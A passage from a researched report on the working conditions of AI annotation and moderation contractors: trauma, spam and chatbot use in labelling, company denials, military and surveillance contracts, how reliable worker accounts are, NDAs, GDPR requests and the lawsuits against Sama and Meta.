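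People who train chatbots report similar problems on a smaller scale. Rachael Sawyer, who worked on Google's content filters, told the Guardian she had panic attacks under pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. In the American survey, 70 per cent of respondents had been asked to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign. Sixty-two per cent had no mental health support from their employer, and only 1 per cent had a limit on the time they spent on such content.

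None of these studies compared the accuracy of moderators who were unwell with that of their colleagues, so they don't show that trauma makes AI systems less reliable. The claim is plausible, because exhausted or traumatised people may make worse decisions, and platforms train automatic detection systems on those decisions. The case for giving moderators better support doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

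### Spam and unqualified workers

Internal records from Scale AI are more direct evidence of bad data. In June 2025 Inc. reported on documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme in which specialists were supposed to help improve Bard. Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale's staff repeatedly complained in project logs about "spam" from unqualified people. Some submitted gibberish or false information, others pasted in text from a chatbot, and some had hidden their location to get onto the project. These complaints are harder to dismiss because they come from the people running the project rather than from workers with a grievance.

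Scale said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached a customer. The logs are consistent with the claim about safeguards, because staff can only complain about spam they have noticed. They don't show how much went unnoticed or whether any of it affected Bard. Google is better placed to know, since it received the finished data.

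A black market in accounts makes workers' qualifications harder to check. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people selling European Outlier accounts, along with offers of training and software for hiding one's location. Outlier sets pay by country, so a European account is valuable to someone in a poorer country. Any degree or language test on a bought account belongs to another person, though the buyer may still be competent. This gives Scale a good reason to check identities, but it doesn't settle whether the checks that noyb complains of are lawful or proportionate.

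Workers who meet every requirement may still use a chatbot to do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The sample was only 44 people, and summarising is easy to automate. In 2026, 404 Media published OpenAI project documents that include instructions for catching such cases, which suggests that clients still consider this a serious problem.

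Low pay and tight time limits probably encourage workers to use chatbots, which can turn a 20-minute task into a two-minute one. But higher pay could also attract more impostors, so a company that raised its rates without improving its checks might get more spam. This is one reason the effect of pay on quality is hard to predict.

### What the companies answer, and what workers value

Companies tend to respond to these reports by describing their policies. Meta told Equidem that it requires its vendors to provide "24/7 on-site support with trained practitioners", and Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, pointed to an anonymous hotline. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms*. ByteDance didn't reply. Equidem gave all its interviewees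 pseudonyms to protect them from retaliation, which may also have made it hard for OpenAI to trace individual claims.

Dias reports that Appen told SOMO it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling, while Amazon said it was "committed to continuous improvement". These statements may be accurate, but a company can formally offer counselling while a supervisor threatens workers for using it.

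Google responds to concerns about quality by saying that it uses ratings in aggregate. Aggregation reduces the effect of random mistakes, as the example of the three hurried raters shows. It helps less with the problem in Lauzon's account of asking Gemini, or with any rule that pushes most raters towards the same error. A company could address that concern by publishing how often its raters agree with a panel of experts who have as much time as they need.

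Scale AI defends its platforms by saying that people choose "when and how much they work", and many workers do value this flexibility. In the American survey, 34 per cent of respondents reported a disability, and several interviewees said that illness or caring for relatives kept them from ordinary jobs. One contractor on Google projects had left a job on a campus after catching COVID three times. Others liked the work or had made friends through it, and many wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved.

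How much the conditions matter also depends on whether a worker needs the money. Someone who labels photographs for fun can stop when a time limit becomes absurd, but someone who needs the income for rent will probably submit something anyway. About 60 per cent of the platform workers in a survey described by UCLA Anderson Review did the work alongside something else. WageIndicator classes only about 8 per cent of data workers as completely dependent on the income, and says some older people treat the work like playing Candy Crush. The American survey found much greater dependence, with 45 per cent relying on their data job alone. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the American survey covered many people with regular jobs at vendors, while the other two looked at gig platforms.

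Contractors can have flexible work without close monitoring. In 2024, contractors who worked on Google Help at Accenture negotiated a collective agreement through the Alphabet Workers Union. It guarantees fully remote work and bans software that tracks their keystrokes and mouse movements.

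## How reliable contractors' accounts are

Most public claims about how companies train AI go further than anything a single worker saw. The claim that Google let Gemini repeat racial slurs, for instance, combines a rater's memory of certain tasks, the wording of a guideline, an assumption that other raters followed it, and a belief about how the finished chatbot behaves. Some of these can be true while others are false, so it helps to split a contractor's claim into four questions:

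- What did the worker see?
- What did the rule say?
- Was the rule in force across the project?
- Did the rule change the model?

### From the screen to the model

Workers are usually reliable about what they saw on their own screens. A rater whose time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 saw the timer on every task and is unlikely to be wrong about it. Workers' memory of a rule's wording is less reliable, and one phrase can reverse the meaning, so a copy of the document is much better evidence. Even when a copy exists, readers may not get the exact words. The Guardian viewed the April 2025 guideline on repeated hate speech, but its article, which Casilli reprinted, gives only what the guideline "essentially said".

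Researchers need evidence from several teams to find out whether a rule was in force across a project. GlobalLogic divided its raters into generalists and "super raters", who included small groups of specialists, and raters in one group may never have received another group's rules. A rater who had worked on five projects told the Guardian that guidelines changed too fast for anyone to enforce them consistently. If so, even a genuine document can mislead readers about what most raters were doing.

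Contractors can almost never tell whether a rule changed the model. "We had no idea where it was going", the same rater said of the work. Cox interviewed a contractor who had rated answers for several AI companies and sometimes chose the worst one on purpose. The contractor wasn't sure the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too. If the finished chatbot repeats a slur when outsiders test it, the guideline could be the cause, but so could a change to Google's filters or to the system prompt.

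Each claim drawn from a rater's account depends on the ones before it, so confidence falls at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 95 per cent sure a rater saw what they describe. If the rater did, the reader is 90 per cent sure that the rule said what the rater remembers. If both are true, the reader is 70 per cent sure that the rule applied across the project, and if it did, 40 per cent sure that it changed the model. Multiplying these gives 86 per cent confidence in the wording, 60 per cent in the claim about the whole project and 24 per cent in the effect on the model. A headline about that effect may then be wrong about three times out of four, even though the rater is honest and nearly always right about the task.

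### What Google's denials cover

After its skipping rule leaked in December 2024, Google said that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, as Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported. Nine months later, it told the Guardian that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

Because of the word "directly", Google's sentence could be accurate even if raters are right to believe they are shaping Gemini. Ratings can be used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot, and a company could describe that effect as indirect. If Google uses the ratings only for evaluation, a poor score could still delay a release or lead engineers to fix a fault.

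The statement also covers only ratings, but some GlobalLogic workers wrote material as well. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, who worked on Google's shopping search, told the Guardian that she was entering information into the model, including details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She knows what she typed but couldn't see whether Google trained a model on it, used it as a reference answer for testing, or threw it away.

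Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reported that Google had "refuted" the idea that raters make its models sound smart. Google had only denied it and had published nothing that would let anyone check the denial.

Another case from December 2024 drew a clearer denial. Contractors noticed references to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on the Google platform where they compared Gemini's answers with those of other models. At least one answer contained "I am Claude, created by Anthropic." Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic’s Claude to improve Gemini AI*, which relies on correspondence seen by TechCrunch, says that raters had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which answer was better, based on qualities such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness. In an internal chat, they commented on how strict Claude was. Claude had refused to answer one prompt, while a contractor reported Gemini's response as a serious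 violation because it included "nudity and bondage".

A chatbot's statement about its own identity is weak evidence, since models sometimes name the wrong maker. But Google DeepMind spokesperson Shira McNamara confirmed the practice in general terms, saying that "in some cases we compare model outputs as part of our evaluation process", and called any suggestion that Google had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini "inaccurate".

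Google's reply supports what the raters saw but rejects a conclusion they didn't have the information to draw. It is firmer than the statement about ratings because it doesn't contain the word "directly". If Google had trained a reward model on raters' choices between Gemini and Claude, most people would consider the denial false. Outsiders can't test the denial, but it is plausible that Google was only comparing the models, since AI companies commonly measure their models against competitors', as The Decoder notes. Google wouldn't confirm whether it had permission to use Claude for this. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing models without its approval, though Google is also a major investor in Anthropic.

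### Work for the military

Sometimes workers can't find out who their work is for. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigated this problem at Appen in a report published on 23 February 2026, which the Pulitzer Center carries in full as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). The reporters saw contracts worth $17 million that military agencies had awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. They interviewed nine former Appen managers, who all said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. They also sent freedom of information requests to several US military units. Most didn't respond or found no records, and one sent 720 completely redacted pages. Appen didn't respond to the reporters.

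The contracts are good evidence that Appen supplied language data to the US military. Some of the data was for a "tactical language interpreter", in a project connected with the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications. That work was worth $145,000, less than 1 per cent of the total. Two other contracts mention Somali, one for a database of telephone conversations with transcripts and the other for Air Force research on speech technology.

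There is much less evidence from the workers. A man the reporters call Ismail, who left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen at various times between 2015 and 2018. He started while living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. The clips were short and unconnected, and even the project manager's name was hidden. Ismail and his friends used to ask one another what the work was for, but they never found out. The language and type of work match the contracts, but they would match a commercial speech recognition project equally well, and the reporters acknowledge that they don't know whether his tasks were related to defence.

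Interviewing more workers probably wouldn't have settled the matter. Appen built a catalogue of speech and text datasets, which it sold to companies that made language software, so it could have sold the same transcripts to a phone maker and an air force. Perhaps nobody at Appen knew at the time of the task who all the buyers would be. One former manager of Somali teams knew that some projects were for military agencies but not always why a client wanted the data. Identifying the tasks that served the military would require records linking particular datasets to particular contracts, which Appen is unlikely to volunteer. In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it says confidentiality obligations prevent it from naming its clients.

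The article's text says that gig workers "may have been" helping the military, but its headline and other writers present this as fact. Three days after the article, Kauffman (2026) wrote in *Done Data Work?* that countless workers had helped the military and had contributed to systems used to surveil Palestine and Venezuela. Dias also treats the military work as established. The bureau had reported Rivet Joint flights near Venezuela and in the eastern Mediterranean, but it didn't know whether anyone had used Appen's data to process what the planes intercepted.

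Kauffman's own experience shows the limit of what a careful witness can know. She labelled aerial images on Mechanical Turk for a client called GeoHIVE, marking whales, cranes and tortoises. Then she got a task to mark border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert. She stopped, looked into the client and found that its owner, Maxar, had contracts with the US defence and homeland security departments. The tasks and the contracts are both real, but the connection between them is an inference, and Kauffman concedes that she may have contributed to a "good" project.

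In two earlier cases, reporters could connect the tasks to a client. One was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI, where the evidence came from the client's side. The Intercept obtained emails showing that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images and labelling instructions to the vendor CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight. Will Pleskow, an account executive there, confirmed the company's role and said the workers hadn't known they were working for Google or the military. Workers alone could not have exposed the project. Those who spoke to The Intercept could say only that such anonymity was normal.

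Workers provided the main evidence about Toloka, a gig platform owned by the Dutch arm of the Russian company Yandex, because its task pages often displayed the client's name. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) reported that people in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh had labelled footage or supplied photographs for NTechLab and Tevian. Both companies supply software to Moscow's surveillance system, and the EU sanctioned them in July 2023.

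The Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Gig Work Feeding the Global Surveillance Industry* (2024) describes how reporters found the tasks in videos and posts where workers helped each other, and listed the client, the task, the person who posted it and the date in a spreadsheet. The date mattered most, because they wanted to know whether work had continued after the sanctions. Two recordings of the same NTechLab task appeared on YouTube within a day of each other in September 2023, and one phone briefly displayed news headlines from 4 September. The evidence on Tevian was weaker because it was a screenshot that a worker uploaded in December 2023 but might have taken much earlier.

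Yandex's Russian arm confirmed in March 2024 that it was still working with NTechLab. Toloka said both companies had dealt with its Russian subsidiary and that the amount of work during the move to a new platform was "immaterial". The case is therefore strong evidence of who ordered the tasks, but it doesn't show whether the police used a version of the software that these workers had helped to train.

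### Where workers' accounts go wrong

People who answer a survey about bad working conditions are more likely to have experienced them. Suppose that 200 of a vendor's 1,000 workers have gone unpaid for some of their work, and that 30 per cent of them answer a survey, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. The survey gets 60 replies from unpaid workers and 80 from the others, so it finds a rate of 43 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent. The way AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents could have produced this kind of error. They then chose interviewees from respondents who had volunteered, which added a second round of self-selection.

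Campaigners can also be careless with figures that suit them. Besides the inflated claim about training, the same study reports that 86 per cent of workers worry about paying their bills, 63 per cent often and 26 per cent sometimes, but those two figures add up to 89. The error is trivial and makes the headline figure too low, but it is a reason to check the arithmetic in such studies before quoting them.

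Workers who have a grievance or are campaigning for a change have a reason to exaggerate. Kauffman, for example, wants platforms to let workers opt out of projects on weapons or surveillance. But workers with grievances are often the ones who know most about a problem, and some of what they disclose reflects badly on them. One contractor admitted to Cox that they had used AI to help train OpenAI's models, and shared an apparent termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Someone inventing a story to get back at an employer would probably have chosen one that made them look better.

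A genuine document may be out of date, as the Bard manuals in Scale AI's open files probably were. Raters describe rules that change within weeks, so an undated page of instructions is poor evidence of what a company does now. A dated page is better, but someone still has to confirm that no later version replaced it.

The contractors who speak to reporters are also a selected group. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers, and all ten had grown disillusioned with their jobs. If half the workforce had been content, a random sample of ten would have included no contented workers only about one time in a thousand. Either discontent was very widespread or, more likely, unhappy raters were more willing to talk. Cox's articles on OpenAI's contractors include an appeal for other prompt reviewers to get in touch, so later sources may be people who read a critical story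 and agreed with it.

The interviews still have some value. Ten unhappy raters can establish that supervisors pressed people to work faster, especially if they describe the same incidents without having talked to one another.

### Independent reports and shared rumours

Several workers saying the same thing is more convincing than one, but only if they learned it separately. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a vendor has told its raters to approve answers they can't check. A worker is four times as likely to report such an instruction if it exists as if it doesn't.

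In a hypothetical group of 100 vendors like this one, 30 have given the instruction and 70 haven't. A worker reports it at 80 per cent of the vendors that gave it and, through misunderstanding or malice, at 20 per cent of those that didn't. This produces 24 true reports and 14 false ones, so 63 per cent of the reports are true.

If a second worker independently reports the same thing, the probability that the vendor gave the instruction rises to 87 per cent. Two such reports would come from about 19 of the vendors that gave it (64 per cent) and about three of the others (4 per cent).

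If both workers are repeating the same message from a chat group, however, the second report adds no evidence, because an error in the message would make both reports wrong. The probability stays at 63 per cent, even if ten people repeat the message. Real cases often fall between independent reports and pure repetition. Someone who read the message and then half-remembered seeing the instruction might be only twice as likely to report it if it's true as if it's false, which would raise the probability to 77 per cent.

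Contractors often learn about a project from one another because their managers tell them little. If Ismail's friends had settled on a theory about their transcripts, a reporter could have heard it from five people and counted them as five independent sources. Workers told the Guardian that GlobalLogic's team had grown to almost 2,000 raters and then shrunk to roughly 1,500. Fraizer's figures are similar, 1,800 falling to about 1,400, but they may not be independent confirmation, since both sets could have come from workers in the same online channels.

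Several news stories can likewise rest on one source. Techzine, The Decoder and Ammon News' *Google is using Anthropic's Claude to improve its Gemini AI* all relied on TechCrunch for the story about Claude, so they count as one report. Copies can also introduce errors. Ammon News attributes the word "false" to McNamara, where Techzine has "inaccurate". The Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* places some of Toloka's workers in East Africa, but the bureau's article names only the four countries in Asia and the Middle East.

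Better corroboration of contractors' accounts comes from other kinds of evidence, such as job advertisements. Workers at Mindrift, a subsidiary of Toloka, told the journalists Kathryn Cleary and Marché Arends that they had waited months for a task while the company kept advertising hundreds of jobs. Cleary and Arends collected Mindrift's public job advertisements every day, as they describe in GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype*. The 5,770 postings had only 238 different titles, and grouping those with identical requirements and descriptions left 144 distinct jobs, an average of 40 postings each.

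Those advertisements exist independently of any disgruntled worker's account. They support the claim that the volume of recruitment was a poor guide to the number of different jobs, but they can't show how much work Mindrift had or why it kept advertising. Cleary and Arends suspected that large-scale recruitment helped to impress clients, and they recorded what the data could show, suggested and couldn't prove.

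### Errors in company statements

Companies know far more than contractors about what happens to a model, but they also have more to lose. During the protests over Project Maven, Google's executives told employees that the contract was worth $9 million. The Intercept reported, based on internal documents, that Google expected it to grow to $250 million. The smaller figure may have been accurate for the first phase, but it gave employees a false idea of the size of the project they were protesting.

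A spokesperson may also sincerely but wrongly deny that a rule exists, because the company may not know what its vendors tell workers. Anthropic said it hadn't known about Surge's list of approved websites, and other clients may be equally uninformed.

Companies more often deny a narrow point in a contractor's account than the whole account. Google and Apple, for example, each denied changing a policy but did not deny that workers had new instructions. Readers should check exactly what the company denied before treating a contractor's claim as disputed.

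The probability example can also be used to weigh a denial. Suppose that companies deny every false accusation and 80 per cent of the true ones. A denial would then lower the probability that the claim is true from 63 per cent to 58, because a company would probably deny the claim even if it were true. An admission would be decisive, since on these assumptions no company admits to something it hasn't done. In practice, the most useful replies are mixed ones, because a company that concedes part of a story has usually checked it. Google, for example, confirmed that it compares models, and OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that personal details can get past its filter.

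### Confirmed, disputed and false claims

The table lists the main cases, with the kind of evidence behind each and what has become of the claim.

| Case | Evidence | Company response | Confirmed or refuted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, 2019 | Seven workers, a screenshot | Amazon said it reviewed a small sample | Review confirmed |
| Google Assistant, 2019 | More than 1,000 recordings | Google said it reviewed 0.2 per cent of clips | Confirmed, also by people recorded |
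| Siri, 2019 | One contractor | Apple said it graded under 1 per cent of requests | Review confirmed, and Apple apologised |
| Project Maven, 2019 | Internal emails | Google referred questions to the vendor | Vendor's executive confirmed it |
| Sama and OpenAI, 2023 | Payslips, documents, four workers | Sama disputed the workload | Workload still disputed |
| Toloka, 2024 | Workers' posts and recordings | Toloka called recent work "immaterial" | NTechLab confirmed as a client |
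| Gemini's skipping rule, 2024 | Internal correspondence | Google played down the ratings' effect | A rater described the practice in 2025 |
| Gemini and Claude, 2024 | Internal correspondence | Google denied training on Claude | Comparison confirmed, training unproven |
| xAI's tutors, 2025 | Documents, seven workers | None | No confirmation from xAI |
| Surge's safety guidance, 2025 | File open to anyone | Surge called it old internal research | Client unknown |
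| Apple's guidelines, 2025 | Two versions of the text | Apple denied a change of policy | Edits not denied, motive unknown |
| Gemini's repetition rule, 2025 | Guidelines, one named rater | Google said its hate speech policies hadn't changed | Neither |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Internal document | Meta confirmed it was authentic | Confirmed, passages removed |
| Appen, 2026 | Contracts, nine managers | None | Contracts shown, no task identified |
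| Meta's glasses, 2026 | Annotators, former Meta staff | Meta confirmed some human review | Review confirmed, details under investigation |
| Project Lily, 2026 | Guides, real prompts | OpenAI conceded that filters miss details | Main points confirmed |
| OpenAI's fired raters, 2026 | Documents, three contractors, a letter | Mercor confirmed that it removes offenders | Practice confirmed, numbers unknown |

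In more than half of these cases, a company confirmed that the practice or document existed. Disputes were usually about its extent, purpose or effect on a model, which are the things workers are worst placed to know. The record probably makes contractors look somewhat more reliable than they are, because reporters tend to drop stories they can't support. A company often couldn't refute a false claim without publishing confidential material.

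No widely reported leak from an annotation contractor seems to have turned out to be a forgery, but a hoax from a neighbouring industry shows how one might work. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit user claiming to be a developer at a food delivery company accused the company of using a "desperation score" to manipulate drivers' pay. According to PR Daily, the post got more than 87,000 upvotes, and the user backed it up with an 18-page "internal" document and an employee badge. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reported that some news outlets lent the story credibility before other journalists exposed it.

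Casey Newton found that the Reddit user had generated the evidence with AI, as he explains in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The Verge had also asked the user for proof of employment and received a badge. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* points out that the badge read "Uber Eats" instead of "Uber". DoorDash and Uber Eats had both correctly denied the accusations.

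Project instructions would be easier to fake than an employee badge, because they are plain text and often carry no logo. Many genuine instructions don't name the client, so there may be no company that could recognise a forgery and say so.

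## Confidentiality agreements and retaliation

Reporters and researchers hear from only a minority of annotation contractors. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer*, its 2025 study of moderators and data labellers, Equidem approached 105 workers in Colombia and 110 in Kenya, of whom 75 and 68 respectively declined to talk. In *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee (2025) blame the refusals on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid workers to share what a company calls confidential. Their explanation came from organisers and union leaders rather than from the workers who refused, some of whom may have been busy or wary of strangers. Workers who speak out could also lose a contract, a platform account or the right to stay in the country.

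### Why workers keep quiet

NDAs deter workers from speaking partly because workers don't know what the agreements prohibit. Onyango, a Kenyan labeller who did work for Meta and OpenAI, told Equidem that he couldn't share anything with his family. A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* had nightmares about the content but was afraid that describing it to a therapist would breach the agreement. It may not have, but workers often sign an NDA without getting a copy, so they can't check the wording and have to assume the strictest interpretation.

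Short contracts make it easy to get rid of a critic, because the vendor can let the contract expire without giving a reason, and the worker has no dismissal to challenge. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, describe a Sama worker whose contract was renewed twice for a year, then for one week, then for three months. One of their co-researchers said that raising concerns made no difference and risked termination. Vendors also had workers train new colleagues, which the workers took as a sign that they were easy to replace.

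On gig platforms, where there may be no contract to renew, a company can end a worker's job by closing their account. The worker then loses future tasks and the task history that could support a complaint, and may also lose unpaid earnings. Companies can also cut off whole countries. Tighanimine and colleagues cite Scale AI's withdrawal from Kenya and Nigeria, which came without warning and left workers unpaid.

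Migrant workers who are dismissed can lose their right to stay in the country as well as their income. Sama brought moderators to Nairobi from other African countries, partly for their languages. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre cites a report that migrant moderators who had sued Meta and Sama would have to leave Kenya if they were dismissed, and would therefore lose access to justice. Claimants can continue a lawsuit after going home, but it is harder to pursue from abroad without a salary.

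When one large client pays for most of a vendor's office, managers there have a reason to discourage leaks even if the client never asks them to. Workers may also fear that a bad reputation will follow them to the next vendor. Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings* describes a lawsuit by 185 moderators who lost their jobs at Sama. They allege that they were then blacklisted at Majorel, the firm that took over the Facebook work.

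### Contracts recovered under European law

Researchers have mostly had to rely on workers' memories of what they signed. Tighanimine and colleagues helped five former employees of two vendors use subject access requests under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask for the documents. Companies normally have a month to reply. Three of the workers, in Kenya, wrote to Teleperformance, the French company that acquired Majorel, and the other two, in Nigeria, wrote to Sama, whose Kenyan companies had employed them.

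The requests ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Each worker first asked whether the company held data about them, then sent a longer request listing the records they wanted. If the company withheld something, the worker followed up as many as three times.

| Worker | Vendor | Employment terms received | NDA received |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Teleperformance | Appointment letter | No |
| W2 | Teleperformance | None | No |
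| W3 | Teleperformance | Contract and offer letter | No |
| W4 | Sama | Contract and offer letters | Yes, at first with a page missing |
| W5 | Sama | Contract | Yes |

Teleperformance accepted requests only through an online form and sent messages from an address that couldn't receive replies. It once sent a worker a broken link to a different form. Its first reply to W1 contained only a policy on how long it keeps records. Later it sent all three workers a link to their payslips, but two could no longer log in and the third couldn't download them.

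The company told W1 that it keeps employment data for five years after someone leaves, as Kenyan law requires. But it told W2 that it had deleted performance reviews, training certificates and attendance records, which it keeps for only 12 or 20 months after closing an employee's account. A worker would need these records to contest a dismissal or prove unpaid overtime, but they may no longer exist if the worker waits two years to complain.

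Sama put the workers in direct contact with its data protection officer and returned four folders of documents. The two workers had similar jobs, but W4 received more background checks and personal records, while W5 received more training and employment documents. W4's files lacked a performance rating and some payslips.

Some of the contracts would make it hard for a worker to prove what the job was. W1 moderated content and trained new staff, but the appointment letter described a "Swahili customer service representative". A recruiter had told W1 that the job would only involve translation. One Sama document set out the scope of the work without using the words "content moderation". Both companies also offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of gross salary for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. Some workers said they had met their targets and never received a bonus. A manager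 could easily use such a vague scheme to penalise someone who complained.

The study leaves open whether the GDPR covers these workers. Teleperformance, which has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands, both initially replied that Kenyan law applied instead. They handed over documents only after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. The GDPR covers data that an organisation processes in the context of a European office's activities, and a company could argue that a personnel file in Nairobi has little to do with an office in the Netherlands. No court or regulator ruled on this, so the study is better evidence that the method can work than that companies have to comply.

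Tighanimine and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not claim that its five workers are representative. All five had already spoken publicly about their work, so they had less to fear than a current employee who had not spoken out. They also had help from a data protection specialist, and the researchers think most people would have given up without it. Teleperformance provided no NDA in response to the requests, so the findings about NDAs rest on two documents from Sama.

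### The terms of Sama's NDA

Sama's agreement is called a "mutual" NDA, which implies that both sides have secrets to protect. Tighanimine and colleagues single out three of its 17 clauses.

- **Scope (clause 1).** Confidential information includes information about employees, personally identifiable information and anything related to the company's operations. On a plain reading, that covers a worker's own hours, tasks and performance targets.
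- **Duration (clause 6).** The duty of confidentiality continues for five years after the job ends. A worker who left in April 2026 on these terms would be bound until April 2031.
- **Court orders (clause 7).** Sama can ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding the worker to disclose something, as well as for money.

An injunction is a greater threat to a poor worker than a claim for damages. A company seeking damages usually has to show how much the disclosure cost it, and may recover little from someone who earned 60,000 shillings a month. An injunction can stop the worker from speaking before any loss occurs, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court.

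NDAs between companies commonly include clauses on injunctions and on duties that outlast the contract, but companies have lawyers to negotiate them. The scope of Sama's agreement is harder to justify, because it could stop colleagues from comparing facts they would need to organise a union. Tighanimine and colleagues don't describe any case in which Sama sought an injunction against a worker, but an injunction clause can deter workers even if the company never uses it.

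The first copy of the NDA that W4 received was missing the page with clauses 4 to 11, which include the five-year term and the clause on court orders. Sama supplied the page after a second request. The omission may have been a clerical error, but anyone who accepted the first copy would have missed two of the most important terms.

### What a narrower agreement would cover

Some secrecy protects users and moderators as well as the company. Without it, workers could copy users' chats and footage. In 2017 the Guardian reported that a fault in Facebook's software had exposed the profiles of more than 1,000 moderators to people they had banned, including suspected terrorists. Casey Newton reported in The Verge in 2019 that the NDAs at Cognizant, a Facebook vendor, were meant to protect users' personal information and keep angry users away from moderators. Moderators told Newton that the secrecy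 also shielded the companies from criticism.

Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee accept that NDAs may protect proprietary data, but they want to bar companies from using them to stop workers discussing their working conditions. A narrower agreement could treat different kinds of information separately, as in this example.

| Information | Main reason for secrecy | Possible rule |
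|---|---|---|
| Users' chats, images and recordings | Privacy | Never copy them or identify anyone, but general descriptions are allowed |
| Colleagues' names and addresses | Safety | Secret unless the colleague agrees |
| Unreleased products, checklists and test questions | Competition and valid tests | Secret until release, or for a fixed period |
| General rating rules | Competition and misuse | Secret only where details would help someone cause harm |
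| Pay, hours, targets, training and health | Mainly reputation | Free to discuss |

The annotators who described what they saw through Meta's glasses would probably have complied with the first rule, because they described kinds of scenes without naming anyone. The contractor who gave VRT the Google Assistant recordings would have broken it, but VRT needed the recordings to confirm the story. A rule that protects users well therefore makes some disclosures harder to corroborate.

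Companies could reasonably object that the rule on general rating guidelines is hard to apply. A rater may not know which details are dangerous or valuable to a competitor, and a client that pays for secrecy won't want to leave that judgement to thousands of workers. The client could instead mark the restricted pages and let workers discuss the rest. The agreement could also state that workers may speak to a doctor, therapist, lawyer or union about anything that affects them, as long as they leave out users' identities. The simplest improvement would be to give every worker a copy of the agreement to keep, in a language they read easily.

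However, better wording in the NDA wouldn't protect someone whose contract is about to expire, because a vendor can end a job without mentioning the NDA. The cases below are mainly about why people lost their jobs.

### Daniel Motaung's case

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, alleges that the company sacked him for trying to form a union. Time magazine published his account in February 2022 and reported that Sama had accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues, and of putting its relationship with Facebook at risk. If that is accurate, one of Sama's own stated reasons was the risk to its relationship with a client. A court would have to examine the coercion accusation separately.

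Motaung sued Sama and Meta that May. The press release for the case, circulated by KICTANet (2022), lists unpaid overtime, unlawful deductions and wrongful termination among the claims. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the lawsuit also accuses the companies of forced labour, because the job advertisements gave no warning of what the work involved. It also alleges violations of freedom of expression and association. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

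Much of the litigation since then has been about whether Meta can be sued in Kenya. Meta argued that it wasn't based there and hadn't employed the moderators. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, calling this premature, according to JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023). The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeal in September 2024. That seems to be the latest substantive ruling in the case, and it doesn't decide whether Motaung's firing was retaliation.

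Under the same appeal judgment, the 185 moderators in the other lawsuit could continue to sue Meta but lost the protection for their jobs. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reported that a lower court had barred Sama from making them redundant or hiring replacements. The appeal judges lifted those orders because the lower court had issued them without hearing the companies or setting an end date. The moderators' settlement talks with Meta had collapsed in October 2023.

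Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In March, Nothias (2026) of New York University described Motaung's case as ongoing, and no later ruling appears to have been published by early December.

More than four and a half years after Motaung sued, no court has found that Sama, Meta and Majorel acted together against him and the workers who joined his protests, although Tighanimine and colleagues write as though that coordination were established. The delay may discourage others, since few people who depend on a monthly salary can wait that long to find out whether they had a right to speak.

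### The dismissals at GlobalLogic

In September 2025 Wired reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products, in at least two rounds the previous month. AFP's figure of almost 250 in September may include some of these layoffs. Andrew Lauzon, the rater who said that colleagues were told to consult Gemini, lost his job on 15 August. He told Wired that the only reason he got was a "ramp-down" of the project.

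Workers at GlobalLogic had been organising with the Alphabet Workers Union and discussing pay on the company's internal social channels. GlobalLogic then restricted use of those channels during working hours. Two dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board. One alleged punishment for raising the issue of pay transparency, and the other for speaking up for himself and his colleagues. Ricardo Levario's complaint appears to be one of the two.

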